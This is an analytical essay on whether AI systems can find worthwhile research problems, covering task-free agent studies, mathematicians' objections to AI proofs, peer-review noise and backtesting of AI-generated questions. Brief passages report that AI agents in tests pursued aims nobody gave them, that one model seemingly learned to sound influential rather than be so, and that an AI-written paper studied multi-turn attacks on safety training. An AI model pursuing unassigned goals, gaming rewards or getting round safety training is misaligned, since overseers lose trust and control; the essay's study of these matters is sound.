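Suppose the model first gives a hypothesis a probability of p₀ and, after seeing the analysis, a probability of p₁. A standard way to measure the change, in bits, is

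surprise = p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

If the model's probability goes from 20% to 90%, the surprise is about 1.65 bits, compared with only about 0.016 bits if it goes from 85% to 90%. Both end at 90%, but the first surprise is about a hundred times as large. A result that turns a high probability into a low one also scores highly.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 real datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science. With the same budget, it produced 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing methods did. This is encouraging, but the system was built to surprise the model. Two-thirds of its discoveries also surprised experts in the field, which is more informative because a model with little information about a subject could be surprised by things every specialist knows. The experts' reactions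 suggest that most of the discoveries were not already common knowledge in the field.

AutoDiscovery has a better claim to problem-finding than Absolute Zero because it searches for surprising facts, which is where Peirce thought abduction begins. Its probabilities can change even if it doesn't care about the answer. People still chose surprise as the standard and supplied the data, so the system could only find surprises in what somebody had thought to measure. A surprise can also be worthless. A spreadsheet error may greatly change the model's probabilities, and so may a real pattern that explains nothing else.

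### Agents without a task

All of these programs worked toward a score. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave language models no score and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

The study covered 18 runs, three for each of six of the leading models in the summer of 2025. Each run had ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

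Every agent found something to do. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 runs is a fair example of an agent finding an adjacent problem. Without being asked about ants, the agent chose to study ant colonies and moved on to algorithms that imitate them, in which simulated ants mark good routes with a chemical trail. While looking at how these algorithms fail, it proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, planned an experiment and wrote a simulation. It had no way to run the simulation, so it checked the code by hand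 and found four bugs. Computer scientists had already published ant algorithms with an "anti-pheromone" by 2002, so the idea was not new to the field, but the agent reached the problem through its own earlier work.

The other patterns look less like research. One Gemini agent predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator. The agent began by rereading its notes instead, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery. An Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and, when the operator questioned the connection, admitted a preference for "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections".

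The set-up probably explains much of this. The prompt described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and included the line "You exist in cycles". Each agent had a description of itself, a memory and one person to write to, which left it few new subjects besides itself, and 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent's own workings or nature. The operator also had some influence. In the run with the failed prediction, the operator told the agent that it had to generate its own goals, and later supplied examples of the topic the agent had picked.

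The set-up can't explain why the models differed, since they all received the same prompt and tools. GPT-5 and o3 turned their freedom into a project every time, and Opus never did. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training, which is plausible. Three runs per model is a small sample, though, and the settings left little randomness in the models' choice of words, so some repetition was to be expected. (Grok also ran with very little randomness and still produced all three patterns.)

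The study therefore counts against the idea that a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. During tests, AI agents have also pursued aims that nobody gave them. But "do what you want" is still an instruction, and the prompt also required the agent to choose what to explore. A person alone in a room with a notebook, no books and one contact might also write mostly about their own situation. Szeider didn't test any people, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better problems.

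## The view that the difference lies in purpose

Many mathematicians say they solve problems in order to understand something, and that an answer without understanding misses the point. On this view, AI could match people at every step, including choosing its own problems well, and still be doing different work.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) is the best-known statement of this view. It is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by late September.

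The medallists grant that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to be landmarks because a solution was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the work until, ideally, a student could read it in a textbook.

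### Why good problems are scarce

New problems are easy to produce, as Pólya's moves showed. In a thread on 8 September, Tao (2026) gave the example of working out the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Most such problems lead to nothing else, or are too easy or too hard to learn from. Tao fears that AI is using up the fruitful ones, which could run short even while new problems remain plentiful.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) describes mathematicians' published lists of open problems as invitations that point newcomers towards promising lines of work, though outsiders may take them for requests for help. In return, whoever solves a problem helps others understand the solution and poses new problems where possible. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years. He counts this as a gain even for himself, because her solution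 opened up many lines of work that he could join.

The shortage would ease if AI could also find fruitful problems. Tao's worry therefore applies most while AI solves problems much faster than it finds them. In the meantime, a mathematician who fears that an AI company will solve a promising problem first has a reason to keep it secret.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem show how much people can learn from failing. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof in Paris. He used complex numbers to split aⁿ + bⁿ into n factors, and he wrongly assumed that numbers of this kind break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do.

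Sometimes they don't. A simpler system than Lamé's shows what can go wrong. Among numbers of the form x + y√−5,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer had already found that the same thing happens in Lamé's systems, starting at n = 23 among the prime exponents. He repaired the damage by adding what he called ideal numbers, which make the factors unique again.

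The repair gave mathematicians a method that proved Fermat's theorem for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. It also led to the concept of an ideal, which Richard Dedekind developed from Kummer's ideal numbers and which algebra students now learn. And it raised related problems, such as which number systems have unique factorization and how far the others depart from it.

Suppose someone had given the Paris Academy a perfectly reliable certificate in 1846 stating that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Nobody could have derived ideal numbers from the certificate. If mathematicians had then lost interest in the problem, they would have known the theorem was true but missed ideas that came from trying to prove it.

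The example has limits, though. Kummer cared more about another problem, extending Gauss's theorem of quadratic reciprocity to higher powers, so he might well have found ideal numbers anyway. People also keep working on a problem after they know the answer if they want something more from it. Gauss published six proofs of quadratic reciprocity, partly because he was looking for a method that would extend to higher powers.

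*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives another example from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten his proof, but Évariste Galois's explanation of which equations have such a formula transformed the subject. Abel's proof shows that human work could also be correct without providing a lasting idea, long before AI.

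### What a correct proof can leave out

An AI system asked whether a mathematical claim is true usually supplies more than a "yes". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use again. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, since nobody could write a correct and enormously complicated proof without grasping some of the ideas that made it work. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede add that an intelligible argument with gaps can also hold a field back, so they want proofs to be both logical and intelligible.

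OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with a computer-checked proof and a manuscript, but De Toffoli and Duede thought it unclear whether mathematicians had yet gained much understanding from it. The answer to this problem is worth little on its own. On 3 September 2026, five days before the announcement, Tao pointed out that engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well, and that neither possible answer would radically change how anyone models the weather. He had hoped that people using AI would solve the problem in a way that prepared for further progress, but feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of new advances.

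Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, notes that human proofs tend to keep traces of where the author struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. Tao expects their exposition to improve, but thinks a proof can also become too smooth, making it easy to read but hard to learn from. He would also like authors to describe their false starts, but current AI tools reveal little about theirs.

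Cohn's title borrows the programmers' term "technical debt", which means work that a shortcut saves today but somebody has to do later. He says AI solutions are often "math slop", which is correct and may contain important new ideas but is cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. Cleaning it up is unpleasant work that earns little credit.

Cohn also argues that understanding matters for problem-finding because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they rarely ask the questions that would help them most. This is convincing about people. It shows that whoever chooses the next question needs to understand the last answer, but that would be a reason to keep people involved only if AI can't choose the question.

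### Extending expertise and bypassing it

Duede is concerned with the loss of what he calls disciplinary creativity, the creative use of a field's expertise on a problem that its experts value. He thinks computers can extend or displace it.

His example of extending it is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by showing that every possible counterexample must contain one of a finite list of arrangements, then using a computer to check the list. Although the computer did an enormous amount of work, it was carrying out a mathematical plan that Appel and Haken had devised.

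His example of displacing it involves a mathematical problem that resembles the card game Set. The game has 81 cards with four features, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same problem with more features. For eight features, the largest collection they knew of had 496 members, until a system called FunSearch found one with 512 in 2023. A language model trained on computer code wrote short programs for choosing the members, another program scored the results, and the model tried to improve on the best programs, about a million times over. By Duede's account, only the scoring program contained any knowledge of the field. The approach may have been creative, but it bypassed the creativity of experts in the field.

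Duede's distinction is useful, but this example is less clear-cut than he makes it. People wrote the skeleton of the program that the model filled in, which took some mathematical knowledge. The researchers could also read the finished programs. In related work, they noticed a symmetry in one and used it to get a further result, so they still learned something from a search that bypassed their expertise. Today's leading models also train heavily on mathematics, which makes it harder to say that their solutions owe nothing to the field's methods. These models may still displace experts, but that loss to experts doesn't show that the models' work lacks mathematical creativity.

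### Three claims about understanding

Writers on this subject often run three claims together:

- AI does not understand.
- AI does not aim at understanding.
- People understand less when AI solves the problem.

Understanding a problem, having a purpose in solving it, and increasing someone else's understanding can each occur without the others. A telescope has no understanding or purpose, but it helps astronomers understand more. An older brother who does his sister's homework may understand it perfectly and still leave her knowing less than if she had done it herself.

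The medallists don't claim that AI lacks understanding, and they even write of "AI-conceived ideas". Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the systems he works with go well beyond fast calculation and already produce "beautiful new ideas", though this is one researcher's impression. A more useful test would be to ask a system which step of its proof fails when one condition is dropped, or how to adapt the proof to a new case. A system that could do this reliably would have the kind of understanding that helps in finding adjacent problems, whether or not it was conscious.

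The claim that AI does not aim at understanding is largely about how companies use it. On 10 September 2026 Tao wrote that AI tools without expert supervision can go straight for a field's official goals, "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". A few days earlier he had proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution, which suggests he thinks the systems could produce one.

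A user can ask a model to explain a proof and suggest what to study next. Training it to do this well is harder, because there is no agreed way to score insight, just as there is none for interesting questions. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, Sanderson (2026) wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", as they have for new proofs. If companies rewarded models for such explanations, the models might learn only to sound illuminating, as Kale and colleagues' model seems to have learned to sound influential. Rewarding explanations by how well readers then solve related problems would be safer, but slow and expensive.

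People's aims are mixed as well. Mathematicians want prizes and jobs, and until recently they had to understand a hard problem to solve it, so their understanding came partly from necessity, whatever their aims. A mathematician who now prompts an AI system for a proof in order to publish isn't aiming at understanding any more than the system is.

### Whether people end up understanding less

This claim is about people, so more capable AI alone would not refute it. Cohn argues that nobody can understand anything deeply by absorbing it passively, which is why mathematics courses set problems. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, makes a similar argument about writing. He asks whether mathematicians better understand the papers they have refereed or the ones they wrote.

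However, a result can contribute to human understanding afterwards. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how AI systems produced a computer-checked proof for one of Paul Erdős's problems, and a person, Sothanaphan, then rewrote it as an ordinary, readable argument. Rewriting a proof in this way is the kind of active work Cohn recommends.

AI can also do some of the explaining. After an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain maps can be reversed, Tao posted a "digestion" of it. Weinreich objects that the digestion itself reported AI-generated thoughts. He compares this to a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The beginner is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, without playing any real chess. But the beginner can do this without understanding the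 games, whereas someone who reads an AI's explanation and can then use it to solve a new problem has learned something.

If mathematicians can properly absorb 100 major results a year and AI raises the supply from 100 to 1,000, they would understand a tenth of the new results instead of all of them, but just as much mathematics as before. They would understand less only if the number they could absorb fell below 100 a year, for example because reviewing the extra papers used up their time or because fewer students learned to do research.

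The medallists fear something like this. They say years of training have served to develop "the ability to formulate new questions and ideas" as well as to produce results. Ting and colleagues had much the same worry about scientists who stop solving problems. The fear is reasonable, but the medallists give no measurements, and the case for it so far rests on mathematicians' memories of learning their subject.

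### Whose purposes count

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone solves the next problem on a list of major ones. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends, for now, on human purposes, desires and experience. AI looks formidable under the checklist model, but a machine that solved every problem on the list might still have contributed little under the generative encounter model.

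This is a sensible way to think about what mathematics is for, but it can make people and AI differ by definition. If progress has to serve human purposes, then AI can't make progress by pursuing only its own purposes, however good its questions are. The mathematician Matilde Marcolli's view, which Baez (2026) quotes with approval, has the same problem. She regards mathematics as a way to make sense of reality and a form of self-expression, which makes AI solutions "essentially irrelevant". This gives people a reason to keep doing mathematics even if AI does it better, but it doesn't show that AI solutions lack anything that the people who use them want.

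Outsiders can reasonably ask why they should pay for human mathematicians' work. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, reports objections from economists, including Joshua Gans, who described the dispute as a "loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Loh thinks mathematicians can answer these objections only by starting from everyone's interests, and he proposes as an axiom that people should help humanity flourish. He then argues that people need to stay in charge, since he knows of no case in which a vastly more capable species let a less capable one control its future. On his argument, people would still have a reason to do mathematics even if AI became better than all of them at choosing problems.

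## Where the views disagree and what a fair test needs

Much of the dispute comes down to three questions of fact about AI:

1. Can it pose questions that prove worth asking?
2. Can it change the problem or the approach when a project goes wrong?
3. Can it form new concepts?

### What each view predicts

Writers who see a difference in kind expect AI to keep failing at one or more of these, however good it becomes at solving problems. Those who think the difference is not fixed expect AI to improve at all three with better training.

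| | The difference is one of kind | The difference is not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions:** prediction | AI's good questions depend on people to supply the leads or sort the output | The share of good questions rises as training rewards them |
| Result against it | From unsorted material, AI picks questions that later prove as useful as researchers' own | The share stays flat through several generations of models trained for it |
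| **Changing course:** prediction | Agents keep the framing they started with and patch it | Agents drop failing plans more readily as they train on longer projects |
| Result against it | Without hints, agents replace a failing framing with one that works about as often as people do | Agents improve at the rest of a project but not at this |
| **New concepts:** prediction | AI only recombines the concepts in its training text | Better models or training methods produce some new concepts |
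| Result against it | A model that has never met a concept forms it, or another that does the same work | Models master a field's existing methods but never reach its next concept, however people train them |

The sceptics' arguments depend on different questions. Good results on the first question would not refute Zahavy's claim about new axioms, and only good results on the third would challenge Jimenez and colleagues, who already credit AI with exploring the adjacent possible. Roli and colleagues' argument bears on all three, but they allow that an algorithm could mimic an organism perfectly, so it is unclear whether any result would change their minds.

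The view that the difference isn't fixed is also hard to disprove. A failure by this year's model is weak evidence about next year's, and someone can always reply that nobody has tried the right training yet. The view is testable only if its holders say roughly how fast they expect the gap to close.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes testing the three abilities separately, which would help. The test for problem-finding would give a system observations, scraps of literature, failed experiments and a few distracting anomalies, and a system that pursued every anomaly would do badly. The test for changing course would start with a badly posed question, or present reliable counterevidence after the system had committed to an explanation. The test for new concepts would measure what the system can do after changing how it represents the problem, without requiring the symbols that people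 use. Leaving the choice of symbols open is a good idea, since a machine might reach Euler's rule about bridges without drawing a graph.

### What no result would settle

Even if AI matched people on all three questions, the Fields medallists could still object to how companies use it, Jaeger could hold that it has no goals of its own, and Marcolli could find its theorems irrelevant to her reasons for doing mathematics. No test score can refute these views, because they are about what research is for and what it takes to have a purpose.

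### Keeping the answer away from the model

A model that has read the answer can pass a test of discovery by remembering it. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model can get the answer from its training text or from a web search during the test, so it isn't enough to end the training data before the answer was published.

One solution is to have a system write questions from past evidence and judge them against later papers. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) does this for the atmospheres of distant planets, using evidence available before a cutoff date. The test is only reliable if the training data for the system's language model also ends before that date. Later papers also cover only what people chose to pursue, so the test would count an excellent question that nobody took up as a miss.

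Another solution is to use a finished but unpublished study, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* A third is to use unsolved problems, such as the 82 from mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). These have no known answers to leak, but also none to mark against, and the benchmark relies on language models to judge the attempts.

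### Counting the failures

One advantage of peer review as a test is that reviewers don't know which papers are AI-written. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that automated systems can produce a paper for as little as $15, so submitting many is cheap.

Suppose a system writes weak papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, and its developer submits 100 of them. The chance that reviewers reject every one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer has about a 99.4% chance of at least one acceptance, at a cost of about $1,500. With only 14 submissions, the chance would still be above 50%.

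Now compare a strong system whose papers each have a 50% chance. If both developers submit a single paper, acceptance is ten times as likely for the strong system, so it is real evidence of quality. If both submit 100 and mention only one success, that success was almost certain either way and tells us next to nothing. Reporting all the results would fix this, because the weak system would have about five acceptances and the strong one about fifty. (The sums assume that reviewers decide on each paper independently. If all the weak papers shared an obvious flaw, the chance of a lucky acceptance would be lower.)

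People face this temptation too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) describes how the machine-learning journal TMLR went from receiving 500 submissions in about 60 days to receiving 500 in 19 days. The noisier its reviews become, the more reason people have to submit a sloppy paper and hope it gets accepted.

Some researchers do report their failures. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites another system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 (0.4%) led to genuine innovations. That rate might still be worthwhile if the 21 were good enough. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all 166 papers that their system wrote in its first public run and obtained human reviews of 140.

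A 2025 conference for AI scientists also published full figures. According to *AiraXiv* (2026), it accepted 31.7% of 82 AI-generated papers and 50.0% of 32 human-written ones. With so few human papers, the difference could be due to chance. People who submit to such a conference also may not be typical researchers.

### Two AI papers that passed peer review in 2025

The first success came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as agreed in advance. That paper reported that a method meant to help neural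 networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked. When the team checked its code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have about a 22% chance of getting at most one acceptance among them, so the result is compatible with a system that writes average workshop papers or considerably worse ones.

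The team reported all three submissions, but people had already done a lot of sorting. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three came from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups, though the 2025 report had put the number of ideas at about forty. People chose which three ideas to pursue and which draft of each to submit. The team replies that the system would have written the same papers without this selection, along with many worse ones. That is true, but people supplied the research taste needed to pick three ideas out of 161. The team also says that it wanted to know whether the system could produce one passing paper, not how often it would do so.

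The second paper passed a more selective review. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* announced that a paper by its system Zochi would appear at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). People gave Zochi the general topic, new ways to get around a language model's safety training. According to Intology, Zochi then chose to study attacks spread over several turns of conversation, devised a method and tested it. People made the figures, corrected small errors and wrote the reply to the reviewers.

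Intology submitted only this paper to ACL, so there were no undisclosed rejections there. But it chose the paper because it thought the work was valuable, and its announcement gives no count of the projects it left out. An ICLR workshop had also accepted an earlier version. Zochi's paper is better evidence than Sakana's that AI could do publishable research in 2025, though how often it could is unknown. Neither acceptance shows that the question was worth asking, which only later work could show.

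### Recording who chose the problem

An AI system can get credit for a scientist's idea if nobody records who chose the problem. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) observes that most tests of AI science agents are built around an existing study that the agent can't see. The agent may do everything else itself, but the scientists who ran the study had already found a phenomenon worth investigating and collected the right data.

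Using open problems doesn't automatically avoid this. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open problems, but for each one a scientist supplies the direction and the conditions for success. This is a sensible way to test whether agents can carry out new research, but a perfect score would not answer the question about problem-finding.

The record should include the opening prompt and also show who chose the data, who decided when a project had failed and who selected the results to show. Tang and colleagues gave their system nine suggested topics and encouraged it to explore beyond them, so its choices were freer than Zochi's but still had a human starting point. The same record should be kept for the people in the comparison, because a doctoral student whose supervisor supplied the topic has not shown much problem-finding either.

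### Giving people the same time and resources

A low score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. *OpenProblemBench* lists adding human researchers as future work. Most mathematicians would solve few of its problems in a week, so a model that solved few might be doing well.

The human and the model also have to be compared on similar terms. Suppose a chemist writes three research questions in a day while a model writes 3,000, and judges compare the best from each. The model has had a thousand times as many chances. If the judges compare the chemist's three with three of the model's picked at random, the model loses the benefit of its speed, and the judges ignore the sorting the chemist did mentally. It would be fairer to give both the same budget and the same limit on submissions, and let the model choose its own three.

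Time can favour people instead. A researcher may have thought about a subject for ten years before the test begins and can ask colleagues about it. A test should at least report the hours, money, tools and help each side had, including whether the people could use AI.

### Whether the judges agree

When judges disagree widely, a result may depend mostly on who judged it. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) report the results.

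| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Chance that the other committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half the papers each one accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. The last row also shows that the 5% in the worked example is plausible, although many rejected papers were near misses rather than weak papers.

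Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half the variation in the 2014 scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions particular to one reviewer. Scores had no significant correlation with accepted papers' citations seven years later, though rejected papers with better scores tended to have more citations. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting poor work than at ranking good work, which is a problem for any test that asks experts whether AI's best questions are as good as people's.

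Agreement among judges doesn't show that their judgments are correct. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but those decisions would often be wrong. This is a practical concern with AI judges because they may share the same errors. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers scored higher on average than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025, but automated reviewers gave the scores.

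Such reviewers can match people on one measure and still be much too generous. On papers from 2025, Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%, the same as one of two NeurIPS committees achieved in predicting the other's decisions. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human committee. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different conferences, but the automated reviewer would probably have been much more likely than the human committee to accept a weak AI-written paper.

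Judges also need to not know who did the work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) took 150 real conference submissions and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. Every AI reviewer gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done all the work.

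## Whether AI asks questions worth asking

Because experts disagree so much about which research questions are good, Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, judged questions against later research. The idea comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices. Mao used several automatic methods to produce questions from papers about the atmospheres of planets around other stars, published up to the end of 2020, then compared the questions with papers on the same subject from 2021 to 2026. The James Webb Space Telescope began sending back data partway through the later period, so astronomers could answer some questions that they could not have answered in 2020.

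### Questions scored against later papers

For each question, software picked the eight later abstracts closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4.1 read them and gave the question two labels. One recorded whether later papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, repeated it without answering it, or not addressed it at all. The other recorded what had happened to the question's premise, such as whether later work had supported or refuted it. Mao counts a refuted premise as a success, because the question had pointed to a published conclusion that was wrong.

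The best example concerns the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 paper had reported much less water in its atmosphere than a planet with the Sun's mix of elements should have. The question was whether the shortage was real or came from the method of analysis, and it included a proposal to check this with independent methods and data. By 2025 three separate analyses had done so and found a normal amount of water. However, the program's original question presupposed that the shortage was real, and a human editor rewrote it before the test. Mao acknowledges that the editors knew the later literature.

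That question came from a pilot with only ten questions. The main test was much larger:

| Source of the questions | Number | Discussed later | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for valuable open questions | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicts in the evidence, put into a template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
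| Conflicts in the evidence, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Open questions that earlier papers had stated | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |

To find the conflicts, a simple program looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, for example where one reported water and the other reported finding none. GPT-4.1 then had to turn each conflict into a question. When Mao instead showed the model 60 abstracts and asked for the most valuable open questions, later papers answered 15% of its questions and refuted none of their premises, compared with 39% and 13% for the conflicts. GPT-4.1 worded both sets, so the difference comes from what it had to work with. It was better at wording a problem than at finding one. (It was also about two generations behind the newest models when Mao published, and those may do better.)

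GPT-4.1 asked broad questions when it chose what to ask. Only 5% named a particular object, compared with 95% of the questions it wrote from conflicts.

However, the scoring partly favours questions about conflicts between papers. When two papers disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so a question about the disagreement has a premise that later work can refute, unlike "How do clouds form on hot planets?" A narrow question about one planet is also easier to answer within a few years, while a broad question that opened up a new field might still count as only partly addressed.

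### Why being discussed is not enough

Discussion in later papers is weak evidence that a question was worth asking. The random templates were questions about whether the main result of a randomly chosen paper would hold up. Nobody had judged them worth asking, yet later papers discussed 73% of them. In a busy field, almost any question about a current topic will attract some discussion within five years. Later papers discussed 96% of GPT-4.1's own questions and answered 15%, compared with 11% of the random ones, but the difference in answers could easily be due to chance.

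Some of the labels are also wrong. For 90 questions, Mao gave GPT-4.1 papers retrieved for a different question. GPT-4.1 still reported that the papers discussed the original question 20% of the time, compared with 74% when it had the right papers.

Memory could also have affected the results, because GPT-4.1's training data ran to June 2024 and so included many of the "later" papers. Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions per method at each cutoff. If memory had helped, the model's own questions should have done worse at the 2024 cutoff, because the later papers came out after its training. They did about as well as before, with 16% answered. The questions from conflicts still did better, with 32% answered and five refuted premises out of 50. Memory therefore explains little of the gap between the two methods.

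### What κ = 0.17 means

A non-expert and a professional annotation team also labelled 90 of the questions independently. They chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the annotators' agreement was 42%, and chance alone would have produced about 30%, so κ is roughly (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.17, or about a sixth of the possible improvement on chance.

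The non-expert's agreement with the professional team was very low. Careful readers don't agree about what counts as an answered question, so the 39% and the 15% depend heavily on who does the labelling. GPT-4.1's agreement with the professional team was slightly higher, at 0.26, but still poor. Two newer models from different companies agreed with each other at 0.60, so comparing only AI judges would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

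The ranking of the methods is better supported. Mao had three AI judges score a sample of the questions, and all three marked more as answered among those from conflicts than among GPT-4.1's own. Two also found more refuted premises among the questions from conflicts, while the third found none for any method. However, all three were OpenAI models, so they may share some errors.

### The missing human questions

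No astronomer wrote questions for the test, so the closest human comparison is a set of 49 open questions stated in the abstracts of earlier papers. Later papers answered 22% of them and refuted none of their premises. That puts them between GPT-4.1's own questions and the ones from conflicts, but with only 49 questions the 95% interval runs from 12% to 37% and overlaps with both. Publication may also have increased the share answered, because other astronomers could read the questions and decide to work on them. The backtest therefore shows that one way of using AI beats another, but it doesn't show whether either beats people.

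Mao has also fixed a set of 200 new questions, dated 17 August 2026, with 50 from each of four automatic methods. Mao will score them against papers published from 2027 to 2030, so there will be no result before 2031. No present model can have read those papers, so if the questions from conflicts still do better, memory can't be the reason. Fifty questions per method would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as 39% to 15%.

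All 200 new questions came from automatic methods, so they can't show whether AI asks better questions than people. Astronomers could fix this with little effort by finalizing their own questions before the scoring period opens in January. The result would still describe methods that were five years old.

*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) provides some further support for mapping the literature first. Its system extracts assumptions, results and failures from machine-learning papers and looks for patterns, such as several methods failing under the same condition. It selected 1,250 papers, identified a final set of 39 gaps, and turned them into 15 groups of research problems. On all but one criterion, five AI judges rated its problem statements above those from the idea-writing part of Sakana AI's system, running on the same small model. This is weaker evidence than Mao's because the criteria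 included clear assumptions and openly stated ambiguities, which the system was designed to write down, and nobody checked whether the problems were worth solving.

### Follow-up questions in mathematics

Human papers appear to raise more follow-up questions than AI accounts of the same problems. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts of 11 problems, on which AI had reported a solution or a substantial advance, with 58 human papers on those problems. Matching texts of similar length gave 31 comparisons. The human papers scored 1.09 standard deviations higher for raising follow-up questions (95% interval 0.39 to 1.90). They also scored higher for explaining methods and stating limits, while the AI accounts scored higher for claiming to settle the problem and for linking different fields.

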